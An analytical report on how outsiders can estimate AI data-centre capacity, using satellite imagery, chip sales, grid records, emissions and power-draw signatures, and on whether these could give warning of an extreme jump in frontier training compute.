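A megawatt at Colossus 2 supports about two and a half times as much compute as a megawatt at Horinger. Compute figures are also less stable than power figures. The estimate used here for Colossus 2 is 1.1 million H100-equivalents, while another for the same month is 1.5 million. Power and compute can diverge even further in forecasts. Epoch AI projects that IT power at Omaha will rise 1.7-fold by the third quarter of 2028, while compute will rise 4.5-fold.

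### How accurate the estimates are

Product specifications suggest that a site's true cooling capacity could be between half and twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. In practice, Epoch AI has found smaller errors. It obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and the model was almost exactly right in both. Where it had some other reference value, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that value. These tests somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because the largest error was initially bigger and Epoch AI then tuned the model partly on the same reference data.

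Overall, 80% of the estimates are accurate to within a factor of 1.4, which is about how much the IT power of the largest site grows in five months.

For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI compared six figures for the power of each building, some from direct reports of capacity and others from the cooling and chip models. The figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW of total facility power, and the analysts chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent.

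Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts applied their model for evaporative cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned that the equipment was air-cooled condensers. They took a second look because the figure was so implausible, but they might have missed a similar mistake that gave a believable one. The cooling model also doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside, yet one building can house tens of thousands of chips.

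Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Some of the rest is in sites under 100 MW, which attract less attention and may together hold a lot of compute. The database began with 13 American sites and about 15% of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Much of the growth in its totals since then therefore comes from wider coverage, so anyone looking for a jump would need to follow a fixed set of sites.

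The launch announcement forecast that five sites would probably pass 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2026, but two of those forecasts look too early. Facility power is 20 to 50% higher than IT power. On that basis, New Carlisle and Colossus 2 were above 1 GW by late November, and Stargate Abilene was at or near it. Microsoft's site in Fayetteville, Georgia, now listed as Fairwater Atlanta, was still below 1 GW even assuming 50% overhead. Meta's Prometheus wasn't among the five largest sites, so it had at most 473 MW of IT power, unless the database now splits it into several sites.

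### Following construction at Horinger

Analysts can date a site's growth without help from its owner, as they did for Huawei's campus at Horinger, in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023. To judge when each building started operating, Epoch AI looked for signs that its cooling was running. Satellite cameras record different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears in the image. Images from June 2025 showed smears on the cooling towers of Building 1, so analysts counted it as operational, with 42 MW.

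In March 2026, water vapour was visible above Building 1, a sign that it was still running. Building 4 had cooling towers but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so the analysts left it out of their capacity estimate. By 12 May, Building 4's fans were turning and cars were parked outside, and the estimate for the campus rose to 87 MW. Building 5 raised it to 170 MW in August. The precision of these dates is limited by the gaps between images, so Building 4 could have reached full operation at any point in the ten weeks before 12 May.

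The forecasts rest on thinner evidence. According to a local government announcement, a construction filing for Building 2 was completed around 23 September 2026. Analysts allowed three more months for installing servers and expected the building to open in late December. For Building 6, due in 2028, they multiplied a reported capacity of 100,000 AI chips by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the wider Horinger New Area. They made the same adjustment for the other buildings. If Huawei had filled every rack, the campus would have about a third more compute than the estimate.

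Outsiders know even less about Bayin Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI lists no company disclosures or permits among its sources for the site's capacity, and it describes ByteDance only as the possible owner and user of the chips. If Epoch AI is wrong about the owner, it could also be wrong about the type of chip.

### Checking company announcements

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two sites with public statements about them. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, had also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the study isn't an independent test of that database.

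The first site is in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna planned 20 data halls of 5 MW each. An image from 3 May 2024, five months before the company announced the project, shows two construction yards and some storage units. On 15 October, Khazna announced that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the previous day supports this, showing a perimeter and a dark line of disturbed earth. A sharper image from November shows that the line is the start of a road.

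A later announcement was less accurate. On 21 April 2025, Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and bare ground at the eastern end. In images from 28 May and 10 June, after the announcement, builders are still laying pale slabs, probably concrete, over the foundations. The metal framework was only nearing completion on 22 August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

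The schedule also slipped. Khazna first promised operation by the third quarter of 2025, but in April 2025 it gave a date of December 2026 for an "initial project phase". Workers were still installing the roof in November 2025, which fits the later date. Anyone relying on the first announcement would have expected 100 MW of capacity more than a year too early.

The second site is xAI's original Colossus, in Memphis. The city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, had published the capacities of two of its substations, 8 MW for an existing one and 150 MW for a planned one. An image from 19 October 2025 shows a third substation about the same size as the second, so the author inferred that it adds another 150 MW. This fits the utility's statement that xAI had requested 300 MW in total. Estimates from the cooling equipment ranged more widely, from about 200 to 500 MW.

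xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but photographs taken from a plane in spring 2025 showed 35, which the author considers a breach of its permits. The October satellite image showed 12.

### The case against satellite images

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their view, it is hard to tell from an image how many chips a site has, what type they are or how much power they use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, 2025) adds that images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres and may not always distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings.

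The Federation replies that images can't show chips but can confirm construction and support broad estimates of capacity. The tests of the cooling model support this for power capacity. But Epoch AI estimates that actual consumption averages 60 to 80% of capacity, and a picture of the cooling units doesn't show where in that range a site falls. The objection about chip types is the strongest, because analysts infer the type from ownership records and dates, and a wrong guess can change the compute estimate by more than the typical error in power does.

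Researchers also disagree about whether images can reveal unknown sites. The Federation thinks the buildings may be too generic to find without already knowing where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, are more optimistic about sites above 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s. They cite an image classifier by Joshua Clymer that recognised every data centre above that size in its sample but missed all four below it. A 10 MW site needs large cooling towers or chillers, which are rare on small buildings. A 1 MW site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a 100 kW site fits in a shipping container.

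Recognising the data centres in a sample is easier than searching a whole country, where even a low rate of false alarms would flag many buildings that aren't data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten also acknowledge that their 10 MW figure rests on this single analysis and assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. They don't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if someone is deliberately concealing them.

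### Chip sales

Sales figures include chips in undiscovered data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales database estimates how many chips Nvidia, the largest seller, has sold by dividing its revenue from each type of chip by an estimated average price. In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia earned $11 billion from its Blackwell generation, which at $33,000 to $42,000 per chip comes to 260,000 to 330,000 chips.

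Nvidia has disclosed enough shipment data to test the method. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwells, excluding sales to China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its total is 2% below Nvidia's, but its Blackwell figure is 15% below. If each Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100s, the model would understate computing capacity by about 7%.

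Estimates for other companies are less direct. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so analysts estimate Google's spending from Broadcom's statements and divide it by an estimated price per chip, based on production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. The estimates for Huawei combine figures from outside analysts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% intervals that mostly extend by a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the central figure. Its estimates for Amazon are the least certain.

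Chip sales give some advance notice of new capacity, because buyers still have to install the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that buyers had received 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but had only 16 million in operation, assuming a one-quarter delay between delivery and operation. Nvidia reports its revenue some weeks after each quarter ends, which shortens the notice outsiders get. Supplies of wafers, memory and advanced packaging give an earlier signal, but they can mislead because some chips go unsold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip components corrects for this unsold stock, including chips stranded by export controls.

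A worldwide sales total doesn't show where the chips are or whether one developer has gathered an unusual number of them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They think more tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. That limit exceeds the estimated capacity of New Carlisle.

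### Electricity records

A data centre that takes power from the grid must ask for a connection, and the request can become public before the site needs the power. In July 2024 the Memphis utility published its plan for the 150 MW substation at Colossus, and by May 2025 xAI was receiving the power. There was less notice of the second request, for a further 150 MW, which in May 2025 the utility expected to supply that autumn. Regional grid operators also publish information about large new users. Epoch AI draws on announcements of new loads reported in 2024 by MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States. Many of these loads were large data centres.

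These records show how much power a company has requested, which may exceed what it uses or ever builds. They also miss electricity from a site's own turbines. Colossus 2 draws power from a dedicated gas plant in Southaven, Mississippi, so requests to the local utility would understate its size.

Meter readings are evidence of how much electricity a site actually uses. A data centre's load is high and nearly constant, while most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night. But cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories also have flat loads, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, and small data centres are hard to pick out among millions of other customers. Readings cannot be used to detect a site before it starts up, and outsiders need the utility's cooperation to see them.

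### Heat and exhaust

Thermal images can show whether a finished building is in use. In March 2026, the British company SatVu launched its second thermal satellite, which has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. A SatVu executive told Payload, a space industry news outlet, that such images let customers see what is happening beneath a building's roof. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* concluded from a thermal review in March 2026 that a 50 MW building on the Vineland data centre campus wasn't operating, five months after its reported start date. SatVu and SynMax both sell this kind of monitoring, so they have an interest in presenting it favourably.

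A site's heat doesn't show what type of computing it does. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a clear thermal image of a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The largest mine there consumes 700 MW. Without other evidence, an analyst could mistake a mine that size for one of the world's largest AI sites.

Gas turbines can also be monitored through the pollution they emit. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) used TEMPO, a NASA satellite instrument, to measure pollution from the Colossus 2 gas plant. They rotated each hourly reading to match the wind direction and averaged the readings over two weeks, so that a plume too faint to see in one reading would stand out. They then subtracted the pollution present before the turbines arrived. In tests on seven power plants with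 their own emissions monitors, the method's estimates were too low by a factor of 1.78 on average, and they corrected for this.

The plume was first detectable in December 2025, at 530 ± 220 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour. Emissions averaged 870 kg an hour after February 2026 and peaked at about 1,250 kg an hour in August. These figures are good evidence of when the plant started and of its growing use, but they don't measure its power output. Gauld and colleagues had to take the turbines' capacity from state records to calculate emissions per kilowatt-hour. By August that capacity was 1,771 MW, nearly twice the data centre's estimated IT power, so an analyst who only counted turbines would have overestimated the IT power. The method also depends on turbines lacking full pollution controls. The 41 permanent turbines in the plant's permit would together emit about 47 kg an hour, too little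 for TEMPO to detect.

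## What a large data centre reveals about training

Since outsiders can find large data centres and estimate their capacity, it is tempting to conclude that they would see an extreme jump in training compute coming. The argument runs as follows:

1. A training run far above the trend needs far more computing capacity than earlier runs.
2. That much capacity needs very large sites.
3. Very large sites are visible a year or more before they open.
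4. Outsiders would therefore have warning of the run.

A developer can't run a million chips without buildings, power and cooling, which are hard to hide. But much of the capacity for a training run of that size already exists, so the run may not require new construction that would reveal it.

### What the largest site could train

SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026. If all of them worked on one run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 30% utilisation, they would complete:

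1.5×10⁶ × 1.979×10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.3 × 8.64×10⁶ s ≈ 7.7×10²⁷ FLOP

That is about 15 times the estimate for Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch AI's listing, but it is much closer to the trend. Fivefold yearly growth since Grok 4's release in July 2025 gives about 5×10²⁷ FLOP for early December 2026. A run that started then would finish in mid-March 2027, when the trend would be at about 7.5×10²⁷ FLOP. The largest known site could therefore just about keep its user on the trend if it were devoted entirely to one run.

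Different assumptions change the result by about a factor of two. Utilisation of 50% would give 1.3×10²⁸ FLOP, and 16-bit arithmetic would halve the total. The lower estimate of the site's capacity, 1.1 million H100-equivalents, gives 5.7×10²⁷ FLOP.

The same run would stand out more if frontier training compute has grown by less than five times a year since Grok 4. GPT-6 Astra may be evidence of this slower growth. According to PC Gamer, Jensen Huang wrote that OpenAI trained it on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which supports the chip type assumed in the earlier estimate that its training used 1.2×10²⁷ to 3.5×10²⁷ FLOP. A 100-day run on all of Colossus 2 would use two to six times as much compute as GPT-6 Astra.

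Future record-size data centres don't obviously allow a jump above the trend either. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion, in Louisiana, to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. A 100-day training run there would complete 1.9×10²⁸ FLOP, less than half of what fivefold growth implies for spring 2028. Developers will need longer runs, higher utilisation or several sites just to stay on the trend, and even more to exceed it.

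### Moving capacity from other work

Final training runs take up a small part of a developer's computing capacity. The rest goes to experiments and inference (running finished models for users). A developer could therefore enlarge a run without adding chips.

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its total power capacity over time, which rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to about 100,000, 390,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training. Anthropic devoted a larger share of its compute spending to R&D. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference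 that year.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. They found shares of 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. MiniMax's figure is uncertain because about 40% of its training cost comes from one model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million.

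These shares show roughly how much larger a developer could make a training run. GPT-4.5's final run used about 7% of OpenAI's R&D compute for a year. A hundred days is 27% of a year, so a run that used every R&D chip for 100 days would have been about four times as large. OpenAI's capacity also quadruples each year, so the last 100 days of a year contain about 42% of that year's compute. A run that used every R&D chip for those days would be about six times as large as GPT-4.5's, without taking any chips away from users.

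Such a run would also tie up many GPUs. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000. When OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs, that would probably have occupied about half of them for three months, which Josh You called "pretty irresponsible". This objection has weakened as capacity has grown. If OpenAI's capacity quadruples again in 2026, to about 7 million H100-equivalents, 200,000 will be only 3% of it.

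The table applies the same assumptions as before, 100 days at 30% utilisation, to runs that start in early December 2026. The OpenAI rows assume that its capacity quadruples this year.

| Capacity devoted to the run | H100-equivalents | FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4 | Multiple of the trend in March 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, lower estimate | 1.1 million | 5.7×10²⁷ | 11 | 0.8 |
| Colossus 2, higher estimate | 1.5 million | 7.7×10²⁷ | 15 | 1.0 |
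| Half of OpenAI's capacity | 3.5 million | 1.8×10²⁸ | 36 | 2.4 |
| All of OpenAI's capacity | 7.0 million | 3.6×10²⁸ | 72 | 4.8 |

The last row is an upper limit that no company would reach in practice. To reach it, OpenAI would have to stop serving about a billion users and train on several generations of chips spread over many sites. The row above it is more conceivable, but OpenAI would have to halt its experiments for three months. Neither scenario would require new construction.

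A developer can also take over chips from other companies. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.6 million H100-equivalents for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. Including OpenAI, the total is 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at that time and that the five developers together probably used less than half. Smaller developers, recommendation systems for social media and advertising, and cloud customers used much of the rest.

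In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone could perform 1.5×10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, three times the total used to train Grok 4. Satellite images could not have shown Anthropic gaining this capacity, because it required no new construction. Deals this large may still be detectable through prices. Epoch AI reports that the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30% and considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause.

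Some forecasts leave out reallocation. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives a rule in which the length of the software tasks that AI can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth of total R&D compute. The rule assumes that training and experiments each keep a constant share of that compute, though an appendix explores what happens if the shares change. This assumption is reasonable for a trend over many years, but it would fail for a single training run that uses reallocated compute, which is the case that matters most to someone monitoring for jumps.

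### Training across several sites

A training run can also be split across several data centres. The simplest way to do this is data parallelism, which Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* explains. Each site processes part of a batch of training data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The sites then combine their results and update the parameters before starting the next batch.

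Google has split training across facilities for years. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told the trade publication DCD that Google trained Gemini Ultra "across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites", but had trained the earlier PaLM-2 in a single facility. According to Lockwood, the chips training Gemini Ultra worked in groups of 4,096, and each group held a complete copy of the model. Google later split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several neighbouring buildings. OpenAI has said it needed more than one cluster for GPT-4.5. It went back to one location for GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

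Microsoft is building for much greater distances. Its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are about 700 miles apart, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*, and a dedicated network connects them. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a company manager describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". This describes the sites' purpose, and Microsoft names no model it has trained this way.

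Training across distant sites is harder because links between sites carry much less data than links within one. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo method works over the ordinary network connections between data centres. The newsletter Data Center Richness concludes that such methods can supplement huge clusters but not replace them, since the largest models still need purpose-built facilities.

When a run is split across sites, the sites are still visible, but the largest one no longer limits how large the run can be. An observer has to add up sites without knowing which ones their users will combine. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects Fairwater Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. That comes to about 1.6×10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, and linking it to Fairwater Atlanta at its present size would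 add a quarter. If a run used many smaller sites, public databases would be more likely to have missed some of them.

### How much warning construction gives

New gigawatt-scale campuses support the claim that large sites are visible early. Among those that Epoch AI tracked in November 2025, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. The shortest time, 12 months for Colossus 2, was xAI's own projection. But frontier training compute can grow fivefold in a year, so spotting even the fastest site built from scratch mostly reveals growth already expected from the trend.

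The last stage, filling a building with chips, is much faster. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that its hardware took about three months to go from delivery to first paid use, and by late 2025 this was down to weeks. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, reported in late September that SpaceXAI planned to have nearly 1.44 million GPUs in operation by the end of the year. If each of the 660,000 new GPUs were equivalent to 2.5 H100s, they would add 1.65 million H100-equivalents, more than either estimate for the whole of Colossus 2 in November. Outsiders would have had about three months' notice. However, SpaceXAI was still building a 1.2 GW power plant to run the chips fully, and a plant of that size is easy to see.

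Replacing old chips gives even less warning. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta planned a 150 MW data centre. By the paper's calculations, it could hold 108,000 H100s or 86,000 of the newer GB200s. The GB200s would give 1.9 times the total training performance, in a building that would look much the same from above.

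Sites that have clearly overtaken their announced schedules are harder to find than delayed ones. Colossus 2 may be ahead of schedule. Epoch AI forecast in November 2025 that it would reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. The higher of the two estimates for November 2026 exceeds that, but the lower falls well short. Fairwater Wisconsin is an example of a delay, as Microsoft paused construction on its second phase in January 2025.

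### Who uses a site, and for what

Even an observer who knew a site's exact capacity a year in advance would still need to find out who will use the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their capacity from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and Epoch AI notes that the arrangement for any given data centre is often secret. Users can also change quickly. Anyone who assumed at the start of 2026 that xAI was using Colossus 1 would have been wrong by the summer, and SpaceX now also rents capacity to Google.

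The purpose of the compute is just as uncertain. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's spending on R&D compute had grown. By Lee's figures, Fairwater Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-scale runs a month in December 2025, or about 4.8×10²⁶ FLOP. That was enough to repeat Grok 4's training almost every month, but no run far larger than Grok 4's became public until GPT-6 Astra nine months later. Capacity sets an upper limit on training but is a poor guide to when anyone will approach that limit.

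### Training in a site's power draw

Electricity use could help show what a data centre is being used for, because training on many chips at once makes power use rise and fall in a regular cycle. In each step, the chips calculate at high power, then exchange results, and many of them wait at lower power until the slowest has finished. Because the chips do this in sync, their swings in power add up. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models training as a signal that fluctuates mainly at about one cycle a second, with a drop of about 30% in each exchange phase. If a 150 MW load behaved like that, it would drop by 45 MW and recover about once a second.

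Engineers study these swings because they can damage equipment. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GPU's power can go from peak to idle within milliseconds during the exchange phase and when a run starts, stops or saves a copy of the model. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) distinguishes three typical patterns: brief dips while chips synchronise, bursts of high power separated by short idle intervals, and a sustained square wave. Faster fluctuations of 5 to 30 cycles a second can be superimposed on the slow ones.

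Public measurements of whole sites are scarce. Ko and Zhu had none for the newest data centres and relied on published studies and data from other supercomputers. Ardestani and colleagues provide some of the best evidence so far, from Meta's cluster of 83,000 GB200s. They confirm that when most of a cluster works on one pretraining job, the swings in individual chips' power use combine into large swings for the whole site. To protect the grid, Meta runs software that keeps the chips busy during gaps in the computation. This removed the swings completely and reduced performance by less than 3%. A steady load is therefore no evidence that a site isn't training, even if its operator isn't trying to conceal anything.

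Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested how well a single meter for a whole facility could tell training from inference. Inference also fluctuates, but the mix of user requests changes constantly, so its power doesn't keep to one rhythm. The difficulty is that the rhythm of training drifts too, for example when a chip overheats and slows all the others down. Their method cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures the strength of each frequency in each frame. It then looks for the path from frame to frame with the highest score:

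score = (sum of *L* − sum of frequency shifts) ÷ number of frames

Here *L* is the logarithm of how far the power at the chosen frequency exceeds the typical level in that frame. The score counts shifts in frequency in steps of 0.0625 cycles a second, so a path can follow a drifting rhythm, but jumping between frequencies lowers its score. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

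At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that operators did not try to hide. A simpler test that looks for one fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a perfectly regular rhythm, but only 59% when the rhythm drifted slightly. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Many existing sensors are too slow. The power supplies in Meta's racks, for instance, average over a full second, and Meta logs the result every few seconds.

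All of these results come from simulations. The training part uses Ko and Zhu's model, which draws on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues devised the inference part themselves and haven't compared it with a real site. Ko and Zhu had treated inference as small and intermittent, which is no longer accurate for companies that use half their compute for it.

Other loads can also look like training. Processing large batches of text offline, or dedicating a group of servers to reading users' prompts, may produce a similar rhythm. The hardware itself may also produce one. On a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured an oscillation of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second that came from the card's own power management. Conversely, reinforcement learning may look like inference, since much of its work is generating text.

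An operator might also disguise a run deliberately. Kimpson and colleagues found that most of the methods they tried either failed or had substantial drawbacks, but they didn't test every possibility, and a few runs escaped detection even after a day. If someone installed a suitable meter, the method could help check an honest operator's declared use. It would show that a large synchronised job was probably running, but not how many FLOP the job had completed or whose model it was. It would also flag training that the site was allowed to do.

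## What counts as an extreme jump

Whether a training run counts as a jump depends on the trend it is compared with. For steady growth, the trend line is:

log₁₀(training compute) = *a* + *bt*

Here *t* is time in years, *a* is the starting level and *b* is the growth rate, about 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year for frontier language models. A model's residual is its distance from this line, so a residual of +1 OOM means ten times the expected compute.

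### Three kinds of jump

A single outlier is one model that lies a distance *d* above the line, while later models return to it. After a step in level, every model lies *d* above the old line and growth continues at the old rate. With a change in growth rate, the rate rises from *b* to *b* + *c*, so the residual grows by *c* every year. The made-up series below give the logarithm of the largest training run each year, with *b* = 0.7 and *d* = *c* = 0.5.

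| Year | Trend | Single outlier | Step in level | Faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 25.7 | 25.7 | 25.7 | 25.7 |
| 3 | 26.4 | 26.9 | 26.9 | 26.9 |
| 4 | 27.1 | 27.1 | 27.6 | 28.1 |
| 5 | 27.8 | 27.8 | 28.3 | 29.3 |

In year 3, the three jumps look identical, each at 3.2 times the expected compute. By year 5, the outlier series is back on the trend, while the step series is still 0.5 orders of magnitude above it and the faster-growing series is 1.5.

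If the jump is an outlier, evaluators need to test that one model sooner than planned, but forecasts for other developers can stay as they are. If it is a step, other developers will probably reach the higher level too, so forecasts and compute thresholds need a single correction, in this case of 0.5 OOM, or about nine months of growth. If growth has sped up, a single correction soon goes out of date. Frontier compute takes 17 months to rise tenfold at 0.7 OOM a year but only ten months at 1.2 OOM a year, so everyone who prepares for new models has to work faster from then on. The first observation is the same in all three cases, so it makes sense to test the unusual model at once and wait for more data before changing the forecast.

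### Measuring the size of a jump

The simplest measure of a jump is the ratio of a model's training compute to the previous record. It needs no fitted trend, but it doesn't account for how long the previous record had stood. In Epoch AI's table of notable models, Google's FLAN 137B (September 2021) has 5.4 times the compute of Jurassic-1-Jumbo, which had set the record three weeks earlier, yet FLAN lies slightly below a line drawn from GPT-3 at 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. The ratio is large because Jurassic had barely beaten GPT-3 after more than a year.

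The residual in OOM accounts for the time that has passed. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the other models' residuals shows how unusual the model is, but the result depends on which models are in the comparison. A residual of 1.5 OOM is three standard deviations if the standard deviation is 0.5 OOM, but only one and a half if it is 1 OOM, as it might be in a dataset that mixes frontier models with small academic ones.

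Dividing the residual by the growth rate instead gives the years of trend progress made at once. Take a model 1.5 OOM above a trend of 0.7 OOM a year:

1.5 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 2.1 years early

The model has 32 times the expected compute. If the previous record was a year old and exactly on the trend, the ratio to that record is 10^(0.7 + 1.5), or about 160. Epoch AI's 90% interval for frontier growth is a factor of 4 to 6 a year, which puts the model between 1.9 and 2.5 years early. Years are probably the most useful unit for people who have to prepare for new models, because they measure how much preparation time has been lost.

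### Jumps in older technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated 2020) used the same unit to study technologies from ships to superconductors. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that the aim was to help judge how likely abrupt progress in AI is and what it might lead to. The researchers looked for inventions that seemed to have caused sudden progress, chose a measure for each and collected its historical values. They compared each new value with an extrapolation from the one before. In their example, a measure stands at 600 units, has been rising by 2 a year, and reaches 800 five years later. That increase would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the new value is 95 years early.

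"Discontinuous Progress in History: An Update" measures a jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equals, and counts 10 to 100 years as moderate and at least 100 as large. Across 38 trends, it found 88 jumps of at least 10 years, 39 of them large. Many of the early trends were too vague to extrapolate with confidence, and only ten events caused a large jump that was also a clear break from the past. Nuclear weapons, for example, brought about 7,000 years of progress at once in the energy released per weight of explosive. The ratings of the best chess programs had no jump of 10 years or more between 1984 and 2018.

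Twenty of the 38 trends contained at least one jump, but AI Impacts had picked trends that looked likely to contain them, so it treats the frequency as a loose upper bound. The size of a jump can depend heavily on the assumed shape of the trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship size had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead on a hyperbolic curve, whose percentage growth rate rises over time. Some events also changed the growth rate. After a record-breaking flight in 1956 that was 19 years ahead of the trend, the airspeed record rose by 129 miles an hour each year, up from 16.

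The cut-offs of 10 and 100 years are useless for training compute because it grows so fast. Growth of 5 times a year multiplies compute by 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, over ten years, and by about 10⁷⁰ over a hundred. If the trend stands at 5×10²⁷ FLOP in December 2026, a model ten years early would need about 5×10³⁴ FLOP, which is over a million times what OpenAI's estimated capacity could complete in 100 days. A run with a thousand times the expected compute would be only 4.3 years early and wouldn't count as even a moderate jump.

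A residual of 1 OOM is a more sensible minimum for an extreme jump in training compute. It means a model has arrived 1.4 years ahead of the trend, and a tenfold difference is well beyond the factor of 3 by which Epoch AI's "Confident" estimates may be wrong. The exact figure is a matter of judgement, and an evaluator who needs a full year to prepare might choose a lower one.

### The first trend studies

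OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, also known as "AI and Compute", was the first prominent estimate of how fast training compute was growing. It covered 15 systems, and each estimate was meant to be accurate within a factor of 2 to 3. Compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind published in 2017. It doubled every 3.4 months, which is roughly a factor of 10 a year.

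The trend of tenfold growth a year didn't last. Had it continued from AlphaGo Zero, the largest training runs would have reached about 4×10²⁸ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. That is nearly 2,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, so anyone still using the 2018 trend as a baseline would have missed any jump.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected data on 123 notable models from 1952 to 2022. They found that training compute began growing faster around 2010, when its doubling time fell from about 21 months to 6. They saw no visible jump in the level of compute at that point, and moving the start of the faster period to 2012 barely changed the results.

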